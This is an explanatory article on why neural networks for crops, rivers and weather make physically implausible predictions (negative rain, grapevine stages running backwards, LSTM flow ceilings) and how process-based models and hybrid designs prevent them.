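# Biologically implausible predictions from deep learning, and how process-based models are used to prevent them

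## Process-based models, neural networks and what counts as an implausible prediction

Agronomists, hydrologists and ecologists use computer models to predict how a crop, river or lake will respond to the weather. Process-based models simulate growth, water or heat step by step, using equations for processes such as photosynthesis and evaporation. Purely data-driven models learn the whole relation between inputs and outputs from observations, without being given scientific equations. Deep learning, which fits neural networks with many layers to data, is the best-known way to build them.

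Data-driven models often match measurements more closely than simulations do, but they sometimes give implausible predictions. A prediction is implausible if known biology or physics rules out an output, or a combination or sequence of outputs. Examples are a crop with negative weight and a grapevine that flowers and then returns to bud break, the opening of its buds in spring. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to prevent such predictions by building scientific knowledge, much of it from process-based models, into neural networks.

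### One day in a simulated field

Wageningen University & Research's *WOFOST* (World Food Studies) simulates annual field crops in daily steps. It tracks states, meaning quantities that carry over from one day to the next: the crop's development stage, the dry weight of its leaves, stems, roots and grain, and the water in the soil around its roots. Each day it updates the states, reads the weather, and then calculates every rate of change, which will alter the states the next day. If it mixed the updates with the rate calculations, some rates would be based on today's crop and others on yesterday's.

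WOFOST measures development on a scale with 0 at emergence, 1 at flowering and 2 at maturity. Development depends on thermal time, which increases each day by the number of degrees the mean temperature is above a base temperature. For example, if the base is 0 °C and a variety needs 1,000 of these degree-days to get from emergence to flowering, a day averaging 15 °C moves the crop forward by 0.015. Development stops below the base temperature, and the stage never decreases, whatever the weather.

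Growth starts with the share of sunlight that the canopy intercepts, usually calculated as 1 − e^(−k·LAI), where LAI is the leaf area above each square metre of ground. APS, the American plant-pathology society, puts k at about 0.6 for upright leaves. At that value, one square metre of leaf intercepts 45% of the light, three intercept 83% and six intercept 97%, so each extra square metre adds less. WOFOST converts the absorbed light into sugars, subtracts what the living tissue uses to maintain itself, and divides the rest among the organs using a table based on development stage. In dry soil, the crop closes its leaf pores and transpires (loses water through its leaves) below the full rate, and WOFOST reduces photosynthesis in the same proportion.

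The link between water and growth is easier to work out by hand in AquaCrop, a model from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that computes growth directly from transpiration. *The AquaCrop model* (Raes, Fereres and colleagues, 2025) lists the values for wheat. On a day when a reference grass surface would lose 5 mm of water, a full wheat canopy transpires 1.10 times as much, or 5.5 mm. The model multiplies this ratio (1.10) by 15 grams per square metre, so the crop gains 16.5 grams per square metre. If the root zone can hold 150 mm of usable water and has 80 mm left, then with no rain, and ignoring evaporation from bare soil, 74.5 mm remains that night, and the next day starts from there. After five such days, 52.5 mm remains. The store is then 65% empty, and wheat starts to close its leaf pores. As the soil dries further, a stress coefficient falls from 1 towards 0, which reduces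 both transpiration and growth.

### Calibration, and why simulations are rarely enough alone

Numbers such as the 15 grams are parameters that modelers have to choose. Calibration means adjusting them until the model's output fits local observations. In *Performance of four crop model …*, agronomists in Faisalabad, Pakistan, calibrated four wheat models on the least-stressed planting date of one season. They fitted the parameters for growth stages before those for growth and yield, then ran the models on the other planting dates and at a second site.

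A model can fit the data well with the wrong parameters. In AquaCrop, grain yield is biomass times the harvest index, the fraction of the plant that ends up as grain. A water productivity of 15 with a harvest index of 48% gives the same yield as 16 with 45%, so yield records alone cannot distinguish the two. This is an example of equifinality, in which different parameters or mechanisms reproduce the same observations equally well.

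Calibration also takes a lot of work. Maestrini, Mimić and colleagues (2022), in *Mixing process-based and data-driven approaches in yield prediction*, found that some modellers adjust only one or two parameters while others fit up to 20. Modellers in AgMIP's *Crop Model Calibration* initiative, part of an international project that compares crop models, consider calibration perhaps the hardest part of putting a model to a new use. Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2025), in *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?*, re-examined three exercises in which many groups had predicted wheat growth stages from the same data. Because some groups had used the same model, they could separate the effect of the equations from the effect of the parameter values. On average, the parameter values contributed more than twice as much uncertainty as the equations. When Wallach, Palosuo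 and Thorburn tested a shared calibration protocol with 19 teams, the spread between teams fell by 22% and the prediction error by 11%.

Calibration cannot add a process that a model's equations leave out. The crop model WOFOST does not simulate weeds, pests, frost or diseases, and very few crop models do. Other equations simplify processes in ways that produce bias, a consistent error in one direction. Many models, for instance, treat soil as a bucket that drains when it is full. This leaves out water rising from below, so Maestrini and colleagues expect systematic errors where the water table matters. Process-based models face a worse problem in lakes. According to Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024), in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*, a leading model of lake water quality has several hundred parameters to calibrate for every lake, and most lakes have little or no monitoring data for this.

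### Training a neural network

A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and repeats this over several layers. The weights start out arbitrary. During training the computer feeds in the weather and soil of fields with known harvests, compares the outputs with the harvests and condenses the mismatch into one number, the loss. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The computer shifts all the weights a little in that direction and starts again, often many thousands of times. A common loss is the mean of the squared errors,

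$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is a prediction and $y_i$ the matching observation. Its square root is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of a prediction error in the units of the quantity predicted. If three yield forecasts miss by 0.5, 0.5 and 1 tonne per hectare, the RMSE is about 0.7 tonnes. Squaring gives the largest miss the most influence.

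To process daily weather data, many researchers use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a time series while updating an internal memory. At each step it computes numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on to the output. The memory plays roughly the same role as soil water and plant weight in WOFOST, but its entries have no units, and no conservation law limits how they change from one day to the next.

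In *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026) forecast regional yields of maize in 36 countries and wheat in 27. For each country, they compared the best data-driven model with the best of three older methods: the process-based model LPJmL, the regional average and a fitted trend. The data-driven model had the lower error in 78% of countries for wheat and 72% for maize, with median error reductions of 11.9% and 8.8%. LPJmL was less accurate even though the researchers had rescaled its output to match each region's past mean and variance.

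For wheat, though, LPJmL was the best of the main methods at telling good years from bad. Its median correlation with year-to-year variation in yield within a region was 0.34. The correlation was −0.05 for the deep sequence network with the lowest error and −0.46 for the trend line, even though the trend line had a lower overall error than LPJmL. A method can get a low error across a country mostly by reproducing which regions are always productive. The benchmark used one globally parameterised version of LPJmL, so its results can't be generalised to all process-based models, but they are a good reason to be suspicious of any single error figure.

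### Four kinds of implausible prediction

The simplest kind of implausible prediction is a value outside the possible range, such as negative biomass. The last layer of a network often computes a plain weighted sum, which can fall below zero. AIFS, the machine-learned weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), frequently forecast negative rainfall for this reason (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025).

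A prediction can be implausible because its values are in an impossible order, even if each value is possible on its own. A vine cannot flower before its buds open, for example. *Calibrating Biophysical Models for Grape Phenology Prediction via Multi-Task Learning* (2025) describes an earlier classifier that put the onset of dormancy, the vine's winter rest, after bud break. Checking each day's output separately would miss this error, because dormancy and bud break are both real stages.

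Adding up a model's outputs reveals a broken budget, such as a field that loses more water than it received and had stored, or energy that appears from nowhere. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) cites energy budget errors of 50–100 watts per square metre for neural networks that replaced part of a climate model, compared with 0.2 for a random forest, a method that averages training examples. Each training example conserved energy, so their average did too, which kept the forest's error small. The comparison slightly overstates the forest's advantage, since the networks caused only part of those errors and a later correction could remove them.

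The hardest implausible predictions to spot are wrong responses, where the output moves the wrong way when an input changes. A yield model might forecast a reasonable 8 tonnes in a warm summer, but 9 tonnes in a summer hot enough to kill the crop. This often happens under extrapolation, when a model predicts for conditions outside the range or combinations in its training data, but it can also happen well inside that range. *Deep Learning for Hydroelectric Optimization* (2024) explains how a neural network for river flow can acquire negative weights for rainfall at some locations while its training error falls, so that more rain there lowers the predicted flow. A single forecast wouldn't show this, so finding it requires changing the rainfall and running the model again.

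### Implausible is different from inaccurate

On a dry day, a forecast of −0.1 mm of rain is impossible and misses by 0.1 mm. A forecast of 4 mm is perfectly possible and misses by forty times as much. Process-based models tend to fail in the second way. Karpatne and colleagues describe their predictions as scientifically consistent "even if they are inaccurate", because poor calibration changes the numbers and leaves the laws in place. (A process-based model can of course respond wrongly too, if its equations are wrong.)

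A network can even gain accuracy by breaking a physical rule. NeuralGCM is a model of the global atmosphere in which neural networks compute part of the physics. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a variant that predicted average and extreme rainfall more accurately than the main version but produced negative rain. When the researchers set the negative values to zero, the error in average rainfall increased. Setting a negative value to zero always brings it closer to the true rainfall at that moment, but the negative values had probably been offsetting excess rain at other times, which made the long-term average more accurate.

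Researchers need to measure implausible predictions separately from accuracy. The violation rate is the share of predictions that break a stated rule, so it misses implausible predictions that no stated rule covers. Anyone can also reduce the violation rate for negative rainfall to zero by overwriting the negative values, but this does not fix whatever produced them.

### Ways of putting process knowledge into a network

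A process-based prior is knowledge from a process-based model or a natural law that researchers put into a network before or during training. (In statistics a prior is a probability distribution; here it need not be one.) Surveys such as Willard, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering and Environmental Systems*, sort the methods for combining the two kinds of model in roughly this way:

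- A penalty in the training loss for breaking a rule acts as a soft constraint, which discourages violations but does not exclude them.
- A rule built into the model's structure acts as a hard constraint, so that the constrained quantity cannot break it.
- Pre-training on simulations means training a network first on a process-based model's output, then adjusting it (fine-tuning) on real observations.
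- Residual modelling keeps the simulation and trains a network to predict its errors, so that the forecast is the simulated value plus the correction.
- A hybrid model runs neural networks and process equations together, each computing part of the result, with a network either supplying the process model's parameters or replacing one of its parts.

Hybrids usually need a differentiable process-based model, meaning one written so that training can pass error signals through its equations. Training can then trace an error in a predicted flowering date, for example, back to the parameter that caused it, and from there to the network's weights. *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Crop Prediction Tasks via Dynamic Parameter Calibration* (Solow, Pesantez-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) uses a network in this way to calibrate a biophysical crop model.

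A little arithmetic shows why a penalty only discourages. *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling and Optimizing Chemical Processes* (2021) writes the loss as

$$\text{Loss} = \text{Loss}_M(Y_{true} - Y_{pred}) + \lambda\,\text{Loss}_{SC}(Y_{pred}),$$

where the first term measures the misfit to observations, the second measures the violation of scientific rules, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Suppose a violation of size 0.03 improves the fit by 0.04. With λ = 1 the violation still lowers the total loss by 0.01, so training favours it. With λ = 2 it raises the total by 0.02, and training pushes against it. Somebody has to pick λ, and if the rule is itself only approximately true, a large value drags the network away from good data.

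A hard constraint does not require choosing how heavily to weigh violations against prediction error, but it protects only the quantity it covers. An output layer that cannot go below zero rules out negative biomass but does not stop a model from predicting that a vine will flower too early. For the quantity it covers, a constraint can also reduce errors other than impossible values. The older version of AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learning weather model, forecast negative rainfall and too much light rain. Clipping negative values to zero would not have fixed the excess light rain. The revised version, with constraints on the outputs, largely corrected both faults.

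## Why a network with low error can still predict the impossible

Training only lowers the loss, so if an impossible prediction doesn't have a higher loss than a possible one, nothing steers the network away from it. This can happen in at least five ways, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Outputs that are right one at a time

In a hypothetical field, plants take up 10 units of carbon in a day through photosynthesis. The plants respire 5 units and the soil respires 3, so the net uptake is 2. A network with a separate output for each of these quantities predicts 10.5, 4.75, 2.85 and 1.9, all within 5% of the true values. But the first three predictions imply a net uptake of 10.5 − 4.75 − 2.85 = 2.9, a full unit more than the 1.9 the network predicts.

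A second network predicts 10.5, 5.25, 3.15 and 2.1. Its errors are the same size as the first network's, and the squared errors add up to 0.345 for both, but this time the budget closes, since 10.5 − 5.25 − 3.15 = 2.1. A loss that adds up the errors of separate outputs gives both networks the same score, so training does not favour the second one. The mismatch matters most when the quantity of interest is a small difference between large ones. Here a 5% error in the gross uptake equals a quarter of the net uptake.

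The loss often covers only one item of the budget. Hydrologists usually judge river models on streamflow alone, using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average flow. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same daily runoff record. One conserved water and scored 0.97. The other lost 15% of its water to a sink missing from its outputs, yet it scored 0.93, well above the 0.75 that a widely cited guideline rates as very good. Neither model was a neural network, so the weakness is in the score and would affect any model fitted to it.

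### The average of two possible seasons

Suppose, in another invented case, that the records for many fields show identical weather and soil, but half the fields flower on day 100 and half on day 120. The cause is something nobody wrote down, such as the variety. Let the stage be 0 before flowering and 1 afterwards, and let all the plants in a field flower on the same day. If a network outputs the value c for day 110, its expected squared error is

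$$\tfrac{1}{2}c^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 .$$

Suppose half the fields in a dataset flower on day 100 and half on day 120, and a network that can't tell them apart predicts each day's stage as 0 (before flowering) or 1 (after). Between those dates, an output of c has an expected squared error of 0.5c² + 0.5(1 − c)², which is lowest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. An output of 0 or 1, the only stages that exist, has an expected error of 0.5. The network with the lowest loss therefore predicts a stage halfway between the two for 20 days, although no field was ever in that state. If the network predicts the flowering date directly, the best answer under squared error is day 110, a normal-looking date on which none of the fields flowered.

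Small uncertainties about today's atmosphere grow into a range of possible futures. A weather model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of those futures, which dampens local peaks, as *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such a forecast is a statistical estimate and should not be read as a physically consistent state of the atmosphere. The effect is less well documented in crop modelling. *NeuralCrop* (Lin, Boers and colleagues, 2025) describes a process-based crop simulation with embedded neural networks, and attributes overly smooth and even physically implausible crop predictions to the same effect.

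### Gaps between the measurements

In a hypothetical trial, agronomists weigh a crop only twice, finding 2 tonnes per hectare on day 40 and 10 on day 100. One network predicts a steady rise between those days. Another matches both measurements but predicts an impossible −1 tonne per hectare on day 70. Both have zero error on these measurements. Testing them on held-out fields would not reveal the impossible prediction if agronomists also weighed those fields only on days 40 and 100.

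D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

Their simplest demonstration uses no neural network, only a standard epidemic model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. β is the rate at which the disease spreads, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, the invented values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two epidemics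 look the same for weeks, but the first peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%.

In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, fits that agreed on the early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started. The data had been generated from the same equations, so wrong equations could not explain the differences. Epidemiologists get around this equifinality by using other evidence, for example by estimating D from studies of patients and β from data on how often people meet.

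The researchers then retrained large neural networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained each network several times, changing only details such as the random seed. In every application, they found models that had nearly the same ordinary test score but behaved differently in stress tests, which check a model's responses to specially designed inputs.

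Later work has found the same problem in other fields. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on financial time series, argues that weakly informative data are consistent with many qualitatively different explanations. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes that medical imaging researchers allow for variation between random seeds before declaring one model better than another.

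A case from astronomy is more relevant to crop and river modellers because it involves a known law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. But the forces it predicted on the planets followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's, so learning to predict the orbits had not been enough for it to learn the mechanism behind them.

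### Drivers that rise and fall together

In an invented climate, the temperature in °C is always one tenth of the solar radiation in watts per square metre, and evaporation in millimetres a day is 0.02 times the radiation. A day with 200 watts per square metre of radiation has a temperature of 20 °C and 4 mm of evaporation. A network that ignores radiation and multiplies the temperature by 0.2 fits every day perfectly, as does any weighted average of the two rules.

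If the air warms by 4 °C and the sunshine doesn't change, the temperature rule adds 0.8 mm of evaporation a day, even though evaporation in this climate depends only on the sun and should stay the same. On a real farm, warming does raise evaporation somewhat, because warmer air can hold more vapour. The mistake is harder to notice there because the predicted change is in the right direction and only its size is wrong.

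D'Amour and colleagues showed the effect of such correlations in real data. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so it is hard to tell which variant in a cluster affects a trait. The researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different set of variants, with one variant representing each cluster. All the models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a model's accuracy in the British group only weakly predicted its accuracy in the other group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

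River models show signs of the same problem. According to its abstract, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* tested LSTMs that had predicted streamflow well in 672 North American catchments. In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short-term rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. The abstract attributes this to learning from correlations.

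### Straight lines beyond the data

Where there are no data, a network's predictions depend on how it is built. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces, so the function continues in a straight line beyond its last bend.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how quickly predictions become linear outside the training data for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width. As the inputs move away from the origin in any direction, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the distance. In their experiments, the predictions of ordinary networks of various depths and widths became almost perfectly straight nearly as soon as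 the inputs left the training range, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

Suppose a ReLU network learns the canopy formula, 1 − e^(−0.6·LAI), perfectly from fields with up to three square metres of leaf per square metre of ground. At three, the canopy intercepts 83% of the light, and interception is rising by about 10 percentage points per extra square metre of leaf. If the network continues at that slope, its prediction passes 100% at about 4.7 square metres and reaches 113% at six, where the formula gives 97%.

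A ReLU network can extrapolate badly even when the true relationship is a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that the idealised network extrapolates a linear rule correctly if there are enough training data and they extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in the training data, or allowed some inputs to take only positive or only negative values, the extrapolation errors became much larger. Correlated drivers also leave out directions, so the invented climate above would cause errors here too. Networks built from tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, extrapolated well when the true function was also a tanh curve and badly on other functions.

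### The ceiling of an LSTM

LSTMs contain units that level off, and this puts a strict limit on their predictions. In the usual design for river forecasting, the prediction on day t is

$$\hat{y}_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_{i,t}, \qquad h_{i,t} = o_{i,t}\tanh(c_{i,t}),$$

where c is an entry in the memory, o is a gate with a value between 0 and 1, and b and the w's are an offset and weights that stay fixed after training. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so does every h, however much rain falls. It follows that

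$$|\hat{y}_t - b| \le \sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|\,|h_{i,t}| < \sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| .$$

The prediction cannot be further from the offset than the sum of the absolute weights. For example, a hypothetical LSTM with an offset of 5 mm a day and weights of 4, −3 and 2 must stay between −4 and 14 mm a day, even after a metre of rain. Hydrologists express streamflow as a depth of water spread over the catchment. The lower limit here is negative, so the bound doesn't prevent a negative flow. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) derived the upper limit for river models in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*.

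In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs, each with 64 memory entries, on 196 Swiss catchments. The networks performed very well by the usual standard, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84. But the average ceiling on their predictions was 73 mm a day, so they could not reproduce a flood of 183 mm that was in their training data.

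The researchers then picked 201 very wet days in 25 of the catchments and replaced the recorded rain with the amounts that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm, after a storm of 304 mm in one day, and their predictions never went higher, even with 1,000 mm a day for several days. In the three catchments with the strongest runoff, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTMs predicted only 6% more flow. Hydrologists would expect the share of rain that runs off to stay the same or grow in larger storms, because more of the ground is already saturated.

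The ceiling explains only part of this, because the predictions levelled off well below it. In most of the one-day storms, the gates around the memory either filtered out the extreme rain or discarded much of what the memory already held. One weakness of the experiment, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine, so the networks received some unnatural combinations of weather.

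A larger flood-forecasting LSTM behaved similarly when Li and colleagues ran its publicly released weights on synthetic weather. As they enlarged the biggest storm up to tenfold, the network turned only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain (7%) into runoff, even though the catchment's soil could hold no more than 320 mm. The catchment was invented and some inputs were stand-ins, so the unfamiliar setting may explain part of the failure.

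### Would more data solve the problem?

Too few measurements may seem to explain all five failures, and there is good evidence that more data help with the LSTM ceiling. Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers on LSTM river models and found that 122 had trained networks on individual catchments. They compared this practice with training a single network on 531 American catchments. In the test period, only 10 observed flows exceeded the joint network's ceiling, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the networks trained on one catchment each. Training on wetter catchments had in effect prepared the joint network for extremes in drier ones.

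The other failures respond differently to more data. In the carbon example, it would narrow the gap in the budget. If every error fell to a tenth of its size, the predictions would be 10.05, 4.975, 2.985 and 1.99, and the missing unit would shrink to 0.1. With unlimited, balanced data the gap would vanish, because the average of many balanced days also balances. But real records are finite, and many omit part of the budget. A longer streamflow record still contains no measurements of evaporation or soil water, so it does little to show whether a model loses water.

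More seasons of data would not fix the flowering curve. They would only bring the network's output closer to 0.5, which is wrong in every field. Recording the missing variable, in this case the variety, would help. The network could also predict a range of possible outcomes instead of their average. Weather forecasters have done this with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that each describe one possible future. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the figure was between 9% and 21%, depending on the model and how far ahead it forecast. This shows that a good part of the smoothing comes from the choice of loss. The test only covers missed extremes, so it does not prove that every member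 of an AI ensemble obeys physical laws.

Whether new data reduce underspecification depends on when the crop is measured. Weighing it once on day 70 would rule out the network that predicts −1 tonne, but adding a thousand fields weighed only on days 40 and 100 would not. Some quantities, such as root weight, are also hard to measure during the season because agronomists have to dig up the roots.

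Correlated drivers are a harder problem to fix with more data. The sunshine rule and the temperature rule would fit a million more days in the invented climate equally well, but a few bright cold days and dull warm ones would distinguish them. Such days may be scarce in real records. Li and colleagues considered a catchment described by six quantities, such as rain, temperature and soil water, with ten levels each, which makes a million combinations. Forty years of daily data contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5% of the combinations, and fewer in practice because many days are similar. A warmer climate will also bring combinations that no past record contains.

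New data from outside the old range move the boundary outwards. In the light example, measurements from denser canopies would correct the predictions up to the densest canopy measured, and the straight line would start there. The boundary also depends on what else is in the data. A temperature that breaks the record in London is normal in a Seville summer, and a global weather model learns from both. This may be one reason why Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles still outperformed the ECMWF ensemble for heat and cold beyond local records, at almost every lead time. For wind, the advantage faded as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer. Earlier tests had found that AI models underestimate records, but those models produced single, averaged forecasts. The researchers point out that even a perfect forecast of the average looks too low when checked only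 on days that turned out extreme.

More data did not fully solve the LSTM's problem either. When Baste and colleagues trained a network with 256 memory entries on the Swiss and American data together, its ceiling rose from 73 to 194 mm, but the highest flow it predicted in the storm experiments was 110 mm, although the largest flood in its training data was 299 mm. It is also unclear how much of the increase in the ceiling comes from network size alone. Adding memory entries automatically raises the ceiling when the weights are random, but according to *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM and network size* (Klotz, Baste and colleagues, 2025), the link is more complicated after training. Baste and colleagues also tried a loss that gave extra weight to the largest error. It raised the ceiling to about 101 mm without a matching rise in the predicted peaks,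 and lowered the median efficiency from 0.84 to 0.75.

Their hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a simple water-storage model, had no such ceiling. In the three catchments with the strongest runoff, its predicted flow rose by 51% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm. It was somewhat less accurate in the ordinary test, with a median efficiency of 0.79, and its highest prediction, 144 mm, was still below the 183 mm flood in the training data. Its predicted flow rose almost linearly with extra rain because the storage model drains each store in proportion to its contents. Hydrologists often expect runoff to rise faster once the ground is saturated, so the hybrid's predictions for extreme storms also depend on an assumption that the data did not test.

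## Grapevine growth stages that run backwards

Wine grape growers plan irrigation, canopy work and harvest crews around three events in the vine's year: bud break, bloom (flowering) and veraison, when the berries soften and change colour. In *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Crop Prediction Tasks*, Solow, Pesantez-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to classify each day as dormancy, bud break, bloom or veraison from daily weather in Washington State. Real vines never go from bloom back to bud break within a season, but in one season that the paper plots, the network predicts bloom, then bud break, then bloom again three days later.

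*Calibrating Biophysical Models for Grape Phenology Prediction via Multi-Task Learning*, a 2025 version of the same work, describes a similar reversal from veraison to bloom and back. Growers use these forecasts to plan one to two weeks ahead. If a forecast gives two dates for the start of bloom, they have no principled way to choose between them.

### How a tiny change flips the stage

Each day the network outputs four probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted stage is the one with the highest probability. Suppose a vine is in bloom on three successive days, and the network gives bloom a probability of 0.51, then 0.49, then 0.51, with the rest on bud break. The predicted stages are then bloom, bud break and bloom, so a drop of two percentage points, which a single cool day could cause, is enough to move the prediction back to an earlier stage.

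The training loss doesn't discourage this because it ignores the order of the days. Solow and colleagues used cross-entropy, which adds up −ln p over the days, where p is the probability that the network gave to the observed stage. For the three days above, the loss is 0.673 + 0.713 + 0.673 = 2.06. If the same probabilities came in the order 0.49, 0.51, 0.51, the loss would still be 2.06, but the predicted stages would be bud break, bloom and bloom, which is a possible sequence that is one day late. Flips are most likely when the weather leaves the date uncertain, because the best probabilities then stay near one half for days, as in the earlier example of fields with two possible flowering dates.

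One option is to accept the first date on which the vine is predicted to enter a stage and ignore any later reversal. *Multi-Task Learning for Budbreak Prediction* (Saxena, Pesantez-Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) did this for bud break alone. Its network was trained to output 0 before bud break and 1 afterwards, and the forecast date was the first day on which the output exceeded 0.5. This gives a single date, but one false alarm can ruin the forecast. For the cultivar (grape variety) Syrah, a network trained on that cultivar's few seasons predicted bud break 201 days early in one season, possibly because of an unusually warm spell. A network trained on all 18 cultivars missed by four days in the same season.

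### Heat only accumulates

The growing-degree-day model predicts growth stages from thermal time, a running total of warmth that WOFOST also uses to drive development. Washington State University sets the base temperature for grapes at 50 °F (10 °C), so a day averaging 16 °C adds 6 degree-days and a day averaging 8 °C adds none. When the total passes a threshold, the model moves the vine to the next stage.

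Suppose a cultivar needs 300 degree-days to get from bud break to bloom and has accumulated 296. A 16 °C day brings the total to 302, and the model predicts bloom. A cold week afterward leaves the total at 302. Because the total can never fall, the model cannot return the vine to bud break.

This depends on counting days colder than the base temperature as zero. In Solow and colleagues' formula, each day adds the difference between its temperature and the base, up to a cap. As printed, the formula has no floor at zero, so a day colder than the base would subtract heat, but degree-day models normally include one.

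The model uses only temperature to represent the weather and treats a warm day the same whatever came before it. Rain, sunshine and the preceding winter also affect how fast vines develop. A recurrent network can use all of this information, but nothing in its structure prevents it from predicting that a vine will return to an earlier growth stage.

### Letting a network set the parameters

Solow and colleagues combined the two. Their hybrid model goes through the following steps for each day of the season:

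1. The network reads 13 weather measurements, including temperature, humidity, rainfall, wind and sunshine, along with the date and a short list of numbers that represents the cultivar. A gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, combines them with its memory of the season so far.
2. The network outputs seven numbers between −1 and 1, one for each parameter of the degree-day model.
3. The program rescales each number to a range that the researchers chose in advance. The base temperature has to lie between 0 and 15 °C, for example, so an output of 0.2 becomes 9 °C. The heat totals for the later stages have to lie between 100 and 1,000 degree-days.
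4. The degree-day model takes that day's parameters and temperature, updates its heat total and outputs the stage.

The researchers made the degree-day model differentiable by rewriting it in PyTorch, a software library that tracks how each result depends on the numbers used to compute it.

With a base temperature of 9 °C, a day averaging 14 °C adds 5 degree-days. If the network raises the base to 12 °C after a week of rain, the same day adds only 2. The extra weather data can therefore slow or speed up the vine's predicted development, but can't reverse it.

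This guarantee also requires the model to store the stage it has reached, as the crop model WOFOST does with its development stage. The network may change the thresholds every day, so a vine with a total of 302 degree-days could pass a threshold of 300 today and face one of 320 tomorrow. If the program recalculated the stage from scratch each day, the vine would drop back to bud break. Solow and colleagues describe their process model as keeping an internal crop state from day to day, which fits this requirement.

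The researchers tested whether the changing parameters mattered by limiting how far each one could move in a day. The hybrid was about as accurate as the ordinary degree-day model when a parameter could move by only 0.001% of its range, and came close to its full accuracy when the limit was 1%. So the gain in accuracy depends on letting the parameters change through the season.

This makes the parameters harder to interpret. The base temperature is a fixed property of the cultivar in the ordinary model, but in the hybrid it changes daily with rain and humidity, so it also reflects influences that the degree-day equations leave out. When the researchers traced one day's base temperature for Chardonnay back to the weather, they found that rainfall and humidity had influenced it most. They suggest that viticulturists could use such findings as hypotheses to test in the field. Until they are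 tested, the findings explain how the network sets the parameter, but not necessarily how the vine develops.

### Sharing data across 32 cultivars

Researchers at Washington State University have recorded growth stages and winter hardiness for 32 cultivars since 1988. The cleaned data include 21 seasons of growth stages each for Chardonnay and Merlot, eight or nine for several others, and two for Syrah. Solow and colleagues left Syrah out of the growth-stage experiments because it had too few seasons to test on, so those results cover 31 cultivars.

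A network trained on one cultivar would have very little data, and a network trained on all the records without cultivar labels would have to predict the same date for early and late cultivars. The hybrid avoids both problems by learning 16 numbers for each cultivar, which it uses as input alongside the weather. All cultivars share the rest of the network. A season of Merlot data therefore helps the network learn how vines in general respond to a warm March, and the 16 numbers for Chardonnay only have to capture how Chardonnay differs.

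Sharing reduced the hybrid's error over the three growth stages to 7.63 days, compared with 9.57 when the researchers trained a separate hybrid for each cultivar and 9.81 when they pooled the records without labels. The shared hybrid was more accurate than the separate ones for 84% of cultivars, by 2.4 days on average, and less accurate for the rest by about half a day. Multiplying the weather inputs by the cultivar's numbers, instead of listing them side by side, raised the error to 11.97 days, which is worse than training separate hybrids.

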